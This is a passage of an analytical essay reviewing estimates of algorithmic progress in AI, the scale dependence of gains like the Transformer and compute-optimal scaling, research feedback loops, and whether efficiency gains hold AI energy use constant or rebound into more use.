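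*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates progress in ability instead of loss. Researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale, with GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, they used three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a generation share a training recipe but differ in compute, and each doubling of compute raised their ability by an average of about 0.12 units.

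Among record-setting models, ability rose by 0.30 units a year beyond what increases in compute explained. Matching that extra gain through compute alone would take about six times as much compute each year, which means the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 12 LLaMA models. The first two generations give yearly improvement factors of 5 and 4, and the third, LLaMA 3.1, gives 20. Extra compute improved the LLaMA 3.1 models less, so the calculation attributes more of the overall progress to methods. The full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

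The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fitted a line to estimate how fast the compute needed for that level fell. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction a year. An average that gives more weight to levels with better data is close to 60-fold.

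| Estimate | What it holds fixed | Yearly fall in training compute | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 0.75 |
| Ho and colleagues | Accuracy in predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8 times | 1.5 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Ability on a combined scale | 6 times (1 to 50) | 2.6 (0 to 5.6) |
| MIRI | Level on a benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 4 to 5.9 |

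The trend lines behind the MIRI figures range from a twofold reduction a year at one level of the index to a 30,000-fold reduction at another. In the comments on the forum version, a critic argued that two models known for using a lot of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had caused the high result. Scher removed both and still got 16 and 44 times a year, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still distrusted a method with such scattered results, and noted that developers increasingly tune new models to do well on benchmarks. Scher's overall estimate, based partly on other studies, is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

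Other sources use different parts of this range. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3 to 60. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold estimate and multiplies progress in methods by growth in hardware efficiency and investment to get a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. At constant energy use, the increase would be smaller, because a company can't keep adding chips without using more electricity.

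### Reaching an old ability and reaching a new one

Scher's title refers to "catch-up" progress, which is how fast the compute needed to match an existing model's ability falls. He separates this from progress at the frontier, where better methods improve the best models. Hernandez and Brown also measured catch-up, because their target was a level of performance that AlexNet had already reached. The claim that performance can rise at constant energy use concerns both kinds of progress. Catch-up helps a user who wants last year's best performance for less energy. But the best performance can rise on a fixed energy budget only if methods save compute at levels of performance that no model has yet reached.

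Catch-up can be faster because developers can build on the first model to reach an ability. They can use its output as training text, or train a smaller model to imitate it, which is called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a language model called BERT with 3% of the compute used to train the original. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT's developers needed, so any test of whether energy use stayed constant has to count both models. Distillation by itself also doesn't give a company a better model than the best it could already train.

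Reducing the compute needed to train a model can also raise the cost of using it. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months later and performed better with a tenth of the training compute. It costs about as much per token but uses many more tokens to reason through an answer, so each answer costs more. Scher's estimate leaves out the compute used for these extra tokens.

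Catch-up can also understate progress. Hernandez and Brown argue that their 44-fold gain leaves out the advance that made AlexNet possible. Matching AlexNet by scaling up the methods of 2011 might have taken a vast amount of compute, but nobody tried. Hernandez and Brown suggest that new abilities could represent a further gain of 100 times or more.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a gain of 0.30 units a year at fixed compute, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so by the central estimate better methods account for slightly more than half of the improvement. Progress at constant energy would be somewhat faster than at constant compute, because chips improve too. If operations per joule doubled every two years, the extra compute would add about 0.06 units a year, for a total of about 0.36, roughly two thirds of the actual rate.

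*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) suggests a smaller share. In its data, training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods that all developers shared made compute only 7.5 times more effective. On a logarithmic scale, those shared methods account for about a fifth of the combined growth. Developers' own techniques accounted for a further difference of up to 61-fold in the compute needed for a given ability, but better technique had its largest effects below the frontier. According to the study, progress at the frontier could slow if it has to rely more on methods and less on compute. Both studies support some progress at constant energy, but they differ on how much of the present pace would continue.

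### Doubts about the exponential rates

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, doubts that training methods have been improving exponentially at anywhere near these rates. He acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, and he revised the essay after readers criticized it. He counts two large advances: the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues to the balance between parameters and text. He thinks other changes to the core learning method since 2018 have improved efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. That would be about 0.4 doublings a year, a little below Lu's baseline.

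He objects to Ho and colleagues' analysis because, if an improvement saves more at larger sizes, its measured effect keeps growing as companies train larger models, even if nobody invents anything new. One reader replied that the data include many models of different sizes and dates, so the statistics should be able to separate the effect of new inventions from that of larger models. But the reader added that compute and time are so closely correlated that the results are very noisy.

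Byrnes also questions a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that methods were improving about fourfold a year. Over seven years, that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain, which Byrnes finds implausible. A reader pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the whole period. Byrnes changed his wording but kept the objection because he thinks Amodei's account still implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold.

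He suspects that some of it comes from counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips and its utilisation, the share of their speed that it can use, falls from 60% to 40%. If engineers restore it to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold improvement in methods. Anyone who has already counted the new chips' full speed as growth in compute would be counting that part twice. Such improvements are also limited, because utilisation can't exceed 100%. One reader collected figures for large training runs, in which utilisation was 30% in 2019 and around 40% in 2024 and 2025.

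To check his view, Byrnes compared GPT-2, from 2019, with nanochat, a small open project that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The cost of training fell from about $43,000 to $73, a factor of roughly 600 in seven years. He guesses that a factor of 6 came from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from better use of the hardware and 8 from better training text. Excluding cheaper hardware, the gain is about 100-fold, or nearly one doubling a year. If this is right, efficiency has improved faster than in Lu's baseline, but much more slowly than in the recent estimates.

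Readers thought Byrnes had left out too much. One listed over a dozen newer techniques that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, his main source, had not tested. Hans Gundlach, who led that study, replied that it deliberately covered only the period Ho and colleagues had examined, which ended in 2023. Byrnes had earlier estimated a three- to fivefold gain since the two large advances, but raised his estimate to tenfold after such comments.

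Much of the dispute is about whether efficiency gains come from better methods or better data. The distinction matters less for energy use than for the history of research, because cleaner training text reduces the compute needed for a given ability, just as a better design does. The exception is text written by a larger model, because producing it takes energy that the usual estimates leave out.

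Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study and of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took up the same problems shortly afterwards for Epoch AI. He accepts that nearly all estimates, including his own, are misleading about where the gains come from. One of his models assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic, Parker Whitfill, calculated that the true growth rate could be up to nine times lower. A tenfold gain each year would also imply that DeepSeek-V3 is a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which Ho finds hard to believe because the two designs are fairly similar. He thinks that better data and the effect of scale both explain part of the gain. Scale cannot explain all of it, because abilities also improved over the previous year, when training compute grew little.

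Ho still thinks rapid progress is likely, and guesses a rate of ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Part of his evidence is that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, even though the two used about the same amount of training compute. From this and similar models, he calculates a gain of two to five times a year. Few comparisons test more directly whether models improve with fixed training compute, though one of Scher's readers suggested that gpt-oss-20b may have learned from a larger model. If it did, the comparison should also count the energy used to train the larger model.

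## The view that algorithmic gains need growing compute

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. If so, a company can stop enlarging its training runs and still get the full benefit of each new method. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They reconstructed the progress of language models from 2012 to 2023 and attribute most of it to two changes that save a larger proportion of compute in larger training runs. If they are right, much of the past gain depended on growing compute, and holding energy constant would slow progress in methods too.

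### Small gains at small scale

Gundlach's team measured each improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a reply to the study from August 2026, gives the example of a method that reduces compute by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. A researcher who tested it only at the smaller scale would consider it a minor improvement.

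The team started with ablation experiments on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each, they replaced one modern component with an older one and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a given loss. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A newer procedure for adjusting the parameters gave a gain of 1.67 times, and a newer way of marking word order gave 1.44 times. Changing how the size of the adjustments varies during training gave a gain of less than 5%.

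Multiplying the individual gains overstates the total because they overlap. Multiplied together, the gains from four changes made since the first Transformers would have cut compute by a factor of 3.55, but a network with all four older components needed only 1.33 times as much compute. With the step from the previous type of network to the Transformer included, the combined gain was 7.9 times, compared with 21.7 times if the individual gains had multiplied. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might run worse than a Model T did because the rest of it was built for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

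Some improvements are hard to test at this size, so the researchers took their gains from other studies: a factor of about 2 for mixtures of experts, 3 for better training text and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Even with these, the total gain at small scale is a factor of about 76. The rate that Ho and colleagues estimated implies a factor of 22,000 over the same period, which is 290 times as large.

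### Two curves with different slopes

To look for the missing gain, the team compared the Transformer with the LSTM (long short-term memory), the main type of language network before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a summary forward from each token to the next, while a Transformer relates each token directly to the earlier ones. The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million, all on the same collection of web text. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the rest:

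**excess loss = A × C^(−α)**

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, so the Transformer improves faster as compute grows. A Transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089. The changes since 2017 therefore lowered the curve a little without making it much steeper, so their gain is about the same at every scale.

The exponents determine how fast the Transformer's advantage grows. At equal excess loss, the LSTM's compute is proportional to the Transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The saving is the ratio of the two, so it grows by a factor of about 2.4 for each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. In the experiments, the saving rose from 7.9 times at an excess loss of 3.4 to 29 times at an excess loss of 2.5. Extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2017, it reaches about 77 times, close to the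 60 times that Ho and colleagues attributed to the Transformer.

The other scale-dependent change is the correction by Hoffmann and colleagues to the balance between parameters and training text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, with ten times the compute going into 5.4 times as many parameters and only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow about equally. A company that follows the older rule starts close to the best balance and moves further from it as it scales up. By the formula in the MIT study, correcting the balance cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 46 at 10²⁵. The study assumes that developers followed the older rule, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

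### The reconstruction

Gundlach's team combined these results to estimate the total gain at a compute scale of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a notable model in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the last column gives each change's share of the sum of their logarithms.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance of parameters and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
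| Changes with about the same gain at every scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the logarithmic gain. The total gain is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' rate implies. Better data, improvements that the study left out or errors in the slopes could explain the difference. At 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the same changes bring only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in ten years.

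Other works often cite higher figures from an earlier version. MIT FutureTech's *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the team's summary of that version, gives a share of 91% because that version extended the calculation to 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, the 2025 level.

### How far the curves had to stretch

The largest Transformer in the experiments took roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to train, by the rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token. The reconstruction extends its curve by a factor of about 65,000. It has to extend the LSTM's curve much further, to the point where an LSTM would match a 2023 Transformer. By the published fits, that takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, over 100 million times the compute of the largest LSTM the team trained. Nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute, so there is no direct check on the factor of 352.

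A small error in the slopes has a large effect over such a distance. The team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs to its measured value, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. When they changed the slope without this constraint, the gain ranged from 17 to 2.16 million times. The wider range is less informative because many of its curves no longer pass through the measurements. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

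The fitted exponents are precise, each with a margin of error of 0.001 or less. The greater risk is that the LSTMs were badly tuned. In one check, turning off a setting that earlier researchers had recommended reduced a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. The team also tried two-layer LSTMs, but these performed worse than one-layer LSTMs at every size. An earlier study of speech models also found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, although other studies found that the type of network hardly affects the slope.

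The experiments show a growing advantage for the Transformer within the range they cover. It is much less certain that the advantage reached hundreds or thousands of times by 2023. It is also unclear whether scale dependence is typical of algorithmic progress or limited to a few inventions. The LLaMA models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allow a weak test. If newer recipes generally worked better at larger scales, each generation should gain more from extra compute than the one before. The slopes for the three generations are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which shows no such trend. But each slope comes from only four models, and the researchers distrust the last one. They consider their data insufficient to test scale dependence in detail, and they assume there is none when they estimate a sixfold gain a year.

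Forethought, a research organisation, argues that the MIT study may understate how much algorithmic gains depend on scale. The study counts mixtures of experts as a constant gain of 2 times, but Forethought cites two other papers in which the gain over an ordinary Transformer grows with compute. The papers differ on the size of the gain, which is estimated at 7 times with 10²² FLOPs in one and 20 times with 10²⁰ in the other. Some gains may instead shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper in which filtering poor text out of the training data helps small training runs but may be worse than no filtering when compute is plentiful.

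### Progress at a fixed scale

A company that holds its compute constant keeps the gains it already has. If it trains its models with 10²⁵ FLOPs, for example, it still gets whatever advantage the Transformer has at that scale. But it misses the growth in that advantage that larger training runs would have brought without any new invention.

Forethought used the earlier version of the study to compare the two situations for 2017 to 2025. With compute growing as it did, efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, it would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. Almost all of that 155-fold gain comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, so a company that had already switched would have seen far slower progress. The last group of changes gave a 2.6-fold gain, which is about 9% a year when spread over 11 years.

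At a fixed scale, progress in network design seems to come in occasional jumps, with small improvements between them. Past averages are little help in predicting when the next jump will come. The correction to the balance between parameters and training text is a special case. A company that had stayed at 10²⁰ FLOPs would have had almost no error to correct, so missing the 3.7-fold saving would not have left it worse off.

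The same models can appear to improve quickly or not at all, depending on what they are compared with. Gundlach's team considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2 times that of ordinary Transformers, a growth rate of zero. For a company that wants to hold energy use constant, the useful comparison is with the best method it already has.

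The 9% a year is probably too low as a forecast for performance at constant energy. It excludes gains from better training text, which the team didn't test, and any gains made after a model has learned to predict text. The study cites an estimate that training models to reason before answering improved them as much as using ten times the compute in the first stage of training would have, though they use more compute per answer. The 9% also counts only savings in FLOPs. FlashAttention, a way of organising a Transformer's calculations so that the chip moves less data, saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so the study's figures leave out a gain that would help anyone with a fixed supply of electricity.

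It is uncertain whether the later stages of training depend on scale. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards a model's successes, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. Forethought thinks it rather likely that this technique works better at larger scale, but notes that nobody has measured how its gains change with compute.

### A ceiling set by training compute

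Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put the argument in a simple formula. Economists usually model AI capability as A × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. In that model, better methods can replace compute without limit. The paper's alternative is

**capability = min(A, T) × T**

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. Suppose T is 100. If A rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles from 5,000 to 10,000. If A then rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because the training run is too small to make use of the better methods. The highest capability that any method can reach is T².

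This ceiling rises even at constant energy use, because chips improve. If chips do 1.3 times as many operations per joule each year as the year before, the same energy gives a training run 1.3 times the compute. In the example, the ceiling then grows 1.69-fold a year. In the first year, T rises from 100 to 130 and the ceiling rises from 10,000 to 16,900.

In practice, this improvement is smaller than it seems. The formula measures capability by the compute that an old method would need, so part of the increase comes from the old method becoming less efficient relative to new ones. On the scaling curve of the methods now in use, the company's compute grows only 1.3-fold each year. After ten years it has about 14 times as much, and with the exponent of 0.063 that Lu uses, its excess loss falls to 0.85 of the starting value. Since 2010, companies have increased training compute four- to fivefold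 a year. At 4.5-fold a year, a 14-fold increase takes about 21 months. Once a company reaches the ceiling, holding energy constant therefore slows the progress that comes from compute to about a sixth of its recent pace.

Cunningham and colleagues offer the formula as an extreme case. At the ceiling, the best method's advantage grows in proportion to compute, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew only as compute to the power 0.39. Real methods probably bring diminishing gains at a fixed scale before they stop helping. Nobody has measured how close current methods are to such a ceiling. A company well below it could improve for years on the same chips by finding better methods.

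A company can also raise T by using more of its energy for its main training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the other 90% to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Moving all its research compute to one run would increase T tenfold. But the company could do this only once, and it would have no compute left for finding better methods.

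### Whether research would adapt

Methods may favour large scale because developers looked for methods that do. Companies expected their training runs to grow, so they had little reason to search for techniques that work best at a fixed size. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that under a lasting limit on compute, researchers would work more on methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical pattern would then be a poor guide to progress at constant energy.

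Some evidence suggests that small-scale progress can be fast when people work on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year at a fixed and fairly low level of performance. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs doesn't explain any of the gain. Because the figure is for training time, it may include better use of the chips' speed. Even so, a gain this large is hard to reconcile with 9% a year, which suggests that the MIT study's list of innovations leaves out much of what helps small models.

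This is still catch-up progress, though. A method that reaches GPT-2's loss with 1/700 of the compute might save much less compute, or none, at the level of the best current models.

Fixed compute could also make new methods harder to discover. Forethought argues that if the Transformer had remained unknown until 2026, even a poor version of it would easily have beaten an LSTM at current scales, because a method that should be 1,000 times better would still be 100 times better when poorly implemented. In a small experiment, the same method might look no better than a well-tuned older one. Gundlach's team also concludes that limits on compute would make scale-dependent methods harder to find as well as less useful. The difficulty of finding them matters less than it seems for a company at constant energy, because a method that shows no advantage at the company's own scale wouldn't help it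 until its chips had improved.

Forethought also thinks that the study's results could raise estimates of progress at constant compute. If each scale has its own set of useful methods, the record at 10¹⁸ FLOPs is weak evidence about 10²⁷, where there may be more of them left to find. This is possible, but so far it is a reason for uncertainty, not evidence of faster progress.

### AI that improves its own methods

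The strongest challenge to the idea of a compute limit is the possibility that AI will do the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a software feedback loop in which AI models find better algorithms, data and training techniques, and the improved models then find further improvements. The loop needs no increase in physical inputs, so in principle it could run on a constant supply of energy.

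For progress to accelerate, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's efficiency, over many doublings. Otherwise, the gains shrink with each generation of AI. The first AI researchers might double the performance of the next generation, which might then manage only a further 1.5-fold gain. Photocopiers also saved time for the engineers who designed the next photocopier, but too little to keep progress going.

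The paper cites estimates from several kinds of software in which doubling research effort generally more than doubled efficiency. On this basis, it gives a roughly even chance that a software loop would make AI progress accelerate. It also argues that efficiency has a lot of room to improve. By one estimate, a person's learning up to adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOPs. If a future model needed 10²⁹ FLOPs to match a person, it would be 100,000 times less efficient. The 10²⁹ figure is a guess about a model that didn't exist, so the calculation gives only a rough idea of the room for improvement.

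Projected gains are much larger with the loop than without it. In the paper's rapid scenario, which includes the loop, algorithmic efficiency grows a billionfold in ten years. In its moderate scenario, which leaves the loop out, efficiency grows 5.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. Both scenarios assume that training compute grows 10,000-fold. If constant energy and better chips allowed only a 14-fold increase, the moderate rule would give about a sevenfold gain in efficiency over the decade. The combined effect of more compute and better algorithms would be equivalent to increasing compute nearly 100-fold at today's efficiency.

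Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* but a different scale. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points on this index. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so each doubling of effort has brought roughly one doubling of efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points of capability double research effort, which means each point must raise effort by about 15%.

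Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point of improvement in AI models raises productivity by 9%. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using the company's Claude models, over a period in which those models improved by 16 points. At 9% a point, doubling efficiency raises research effort only about 1.5-fold, so each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported gain is very likely overstated. They also think the effect of each point has been increasing, so the feedback loop may become self-sustaining later. Until then, AI can speed up research, but not enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or compute.

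METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, took a more direct measurement by having AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while further spending on human researchers continued to bring gains. The result comes from a single run on one task, but it fits the idea that agents soon use up the easy improvements, which would limit what a software loop could do.

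### The compute needed for experiments

Research also uses compute. A new method may seem promising but fail in training, so researchers have to train models to test it. AI systems doing the research would still have to run these tests, and would use compute themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If energy use stays constant, any extra compute for AI systems doing research has to come from more efficient chips and models or be taken from other uses, such as experiments, training and answering customers.

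How much this slows research depends on whether more thinking can replace experiments. Researchers could make more progress with a fixed amount of compute if they chose their experiments better or learned as much from smaller ones. Otherwise, even a laboratory with a million AI researchers would have to wait for its results. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily staff can replace compute, using AI companies' responses to changes in the relative cost of the two, but their results were inconclusive.

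In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, research effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing an AI model. For a rough calculation, suppose that the rest is compute and that the number of researchers triples each year, as it roughly has. If compute also triples, so do research effort and algorithmic efficiency. If energy use is constant and compute grows only 1.3-fold a year, research effort grows by 3^(1/3) × 1.3^(2/3), or about 1.7-fold a year. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency would then grow at that same rate instead of tripling each year.

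This estimate assumes that companies can keep tripling their research staff, or use AI researchers that need little compute instead. If the number of researchers also stayed constant, algorithmic efficiency would grow about 1.2-fold a year. The estimate also assumes that researchers and compute keep the same shares of research spending. If researchers can't replace experiments, scarce compute will take up a growing share of the cost of research, and efficiency growth will fall towards 1.3-fold a year even if the number of researchers keeps tripling.

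## The view that saved energy is spent on more use

Lu's model and the MIT study both concern how much progress a fixed supply of energy allows, but AI companies do not work with a fixed supply. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will put nearly every saving into more use, longer reasoning or larger models, so better efficiency will not hold AI's energy use constant.

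This does not contradict the claim that performance could rise at constant energy. If companies can turn any saving into better reasoning, a company with a fixed electricity supply could do the same. Desislavov and colleagues made their conclusion conditional on a constant number of uses. The objection is to that condition, and it also applies to the amount of reasoning in each use.

### How rebound works

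Rebound is economists' term for the extra energy use that follows an efficiency gain, usually given as a percentage of the energy the gain should have saved. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector of an economy became 5% more energy-efficient. Energy use fell by 3.5% in the short run and 2.5% in the long run, a rebound of 30% and then 50%. If rebound exceeds 100%, energy use rises. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons described such a case, in which more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal because they made it worth burning for more purposes.

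By the break-even rule, use can double after a 50% saving in energy per use, or grow tenfold after a 90% saving, before total energy rises. Whether use grows that much depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1%. If the price of an answer falls in proportion to its energy use, cutting energy per answer by a factor of g multiplies the number of answers by g^e and total energy by g^(e−1), where e is the elasticity. With a tenfold saving and an elasticity of 0.7, the number of answers grows fivefold and total energy halves. With an elasticity of 1.2, the number of answers grows almost 16-fold and total energy rises by nearly 60%.

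The price of AI doesn't closely follow its energy use, because electricity costs little compared with hardware, as Ostrovsky (2026) notes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*. A chip that uses half the electricity but costs the same per operation hardly lowers the price of an answer, so it should cause little rebound. A better algorithm also saves chip time, so it can lower the price further and cause much more rebound.

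### Why demand for reasoning might keep growing

Wiesner and colleagues argue that rebound in computing used to be limited because demand eventually stopped responding to lower prices. People can only watch so many videos or make so many searches. The first large language models were limited instead by the supply of good human text. Once a model had learned from most of it, more compute brought diminishing returns, and developers turned to smaller and cheaper models.

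Reasoning models can use extra compute without needing more human text or attention. A model can write out intermediate steps before it answers, explore several lines of reasoning and drop the weak ones, or check and correct its own work. In training, it can attempt problems and learn from the results, which a second model judges. Wiesner and colleagues therefore think demand for compute has no natural saturation point. Even if hardware became 10 times more efficient and software 1,000 times, they expect companies would probably use the gains for deeper reasoning and more deployment.

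For that to happen, computation would have to grow 10,000-fold. The paper shows that reasoning models can use more compute, but this doesn't show that anyone will pay for it. Someone who wants a recipe has no reason to pay for ten times as much reasoning if the first answer was fine. Harder tasks, such as proving a theorem or finding a fault in a large program, may justify far more, and an AI agent can work in the background without anyone reading each step. How much of the demand comes from such tasks is an empirical question, and the paper doesn't estimate the elasticity of demand.

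The evidence for this view is the pace of construction. xAI said it built a data centre called Colossus in 122 days and then doubled it to 200,000 GPUs within weeks. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants to be able to add a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. A year at that rate would add 52 gigawatts, about three times the average draw of all AI-focused data centres in 2025. Such plans show that companies expect demand to grow a great deal, but demand could still level off, and companies may not carry out the plans.

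### Cheaper AI and spending on compute

Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in a more carefully argued essay, written shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models, and many commentators predicted lower demand for chips. Others replied that greater efficiency would raise demand, as Jevons had argued for coal. Epoch AI considers this comparison weak, because most studies of modern energy markets find that rebound is too small to raise total energy use. Better fuel economy in cars, for example, has tended to cut costs without increasing fuel use, although more efficient use of water has often increased consumption.

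In Epoch's account, AI's share of total spending depends on how readily buyers replace other things with AI when AI gets cheaper, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. As AI's price falls, its share grows if the elasticity is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

The essay gives two reasons to expect growth. First, better methods raise the performance a company can expect from a very large training run, which makes the run a better investment. This holds only for methods that still work at the largest scale, which largely excludes distillation. Second, cheap and capable AI can replace other inputs, above all human work. Labour receives about 60% of US economic output, while spending on all computing hardware is about 0.6%, so AI that could do any job might raise hardware spending 100-fold.

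The history of computing supports both sides. The cost of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of US output in 2000, but then declined as a share of output even though computation kept getting cheaper. Epoch attributes the decline to markets filling up, since a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one. It accepts that the same could happen with AI. If most people already had a chatbot that was good enough, halving the compute per answer would mainly reduce total compute.

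Spending on AI compute has grown more than 1,000-fold while better methods have cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year. According to the essay, this directly contradicts the idea that algorithmic progress reduces spending. The savings have not stopped spending from growing, but investors might have spent more anyway because the models were becoming useful, and the two trends alone aren't enough to distinguish that from rebound. The argument is also about money, and energy use grows in step with spending only if companies get about as many watts per dollar as before.

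### The plateau of 2010 to 2018

Data centres are the best counterexample to this view. *Recalibrating Global Data Center Energy-use Estimates* (Masanet et al., *Science*, 2020) reports that their computation grew by 550% from 2010 to 2018, while their electricity use rose by only about 6%, to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh). The paper measures computation in compute instances, roughly the number of physical or virtual servers at work, rather than in FLOPs. Earlier studies had extrapolated from past growth and concluded that energy use was rising rapidly.

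The Aspen Global Change Institute's *March 2020 Research Review* lists three main causes. Servers and storage drives became more efficient. Virtualisation, software that lets one server do the work of several, left fewer machines half idle. And most computing moved to large data centres with better cooling and power systems. In 2010, smaller traditional centres held 79% of compute instances, according to Data Center Knowledge, a trade publication. By 2018, cloud data centres held 89%.

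Data centers' total energy use stayed nearly flat from 2010 to 2018, instead of rising clearly, because of the move to better buildings. The computing equipment used 92 TWh in 2010 and 130 TWh in 2018, an increase of 41%. Mytton's *How much energy do data centers use?* gives the 2010 total as 193 TWh, which leaves about 101 TWh for everything else, mostly cooling and power conversion. By 2018 that remainder had fallen to about 75 TWh, and average PUE had fallen from 2.1 to 1.6. If PUE had stayed at 2.1, the 2018 total would have been about 273 TWh instead of about 205 TWh.

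AI companies can't repeat most of that saving, because the best sites are already close to the minimum PUE of 1. Virtualisation would also save less, because a large language model can keep many chips busy by itself. Companies already process many users' requests together to make fuller use of the chips.

More efficient equipment can still help. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that leading AI chips do 1.3 times as many operations per joule each year. That alone would have offset the growth of the 2010s, when demand rose 550% in eight years, or 26% a year. Total efficiency improved by about 25% a year, so energy use could plateau while demand kept growing at that moderate rate. AI has been growing much faster, with training compute for the largest models rising four- to fivefold a year.

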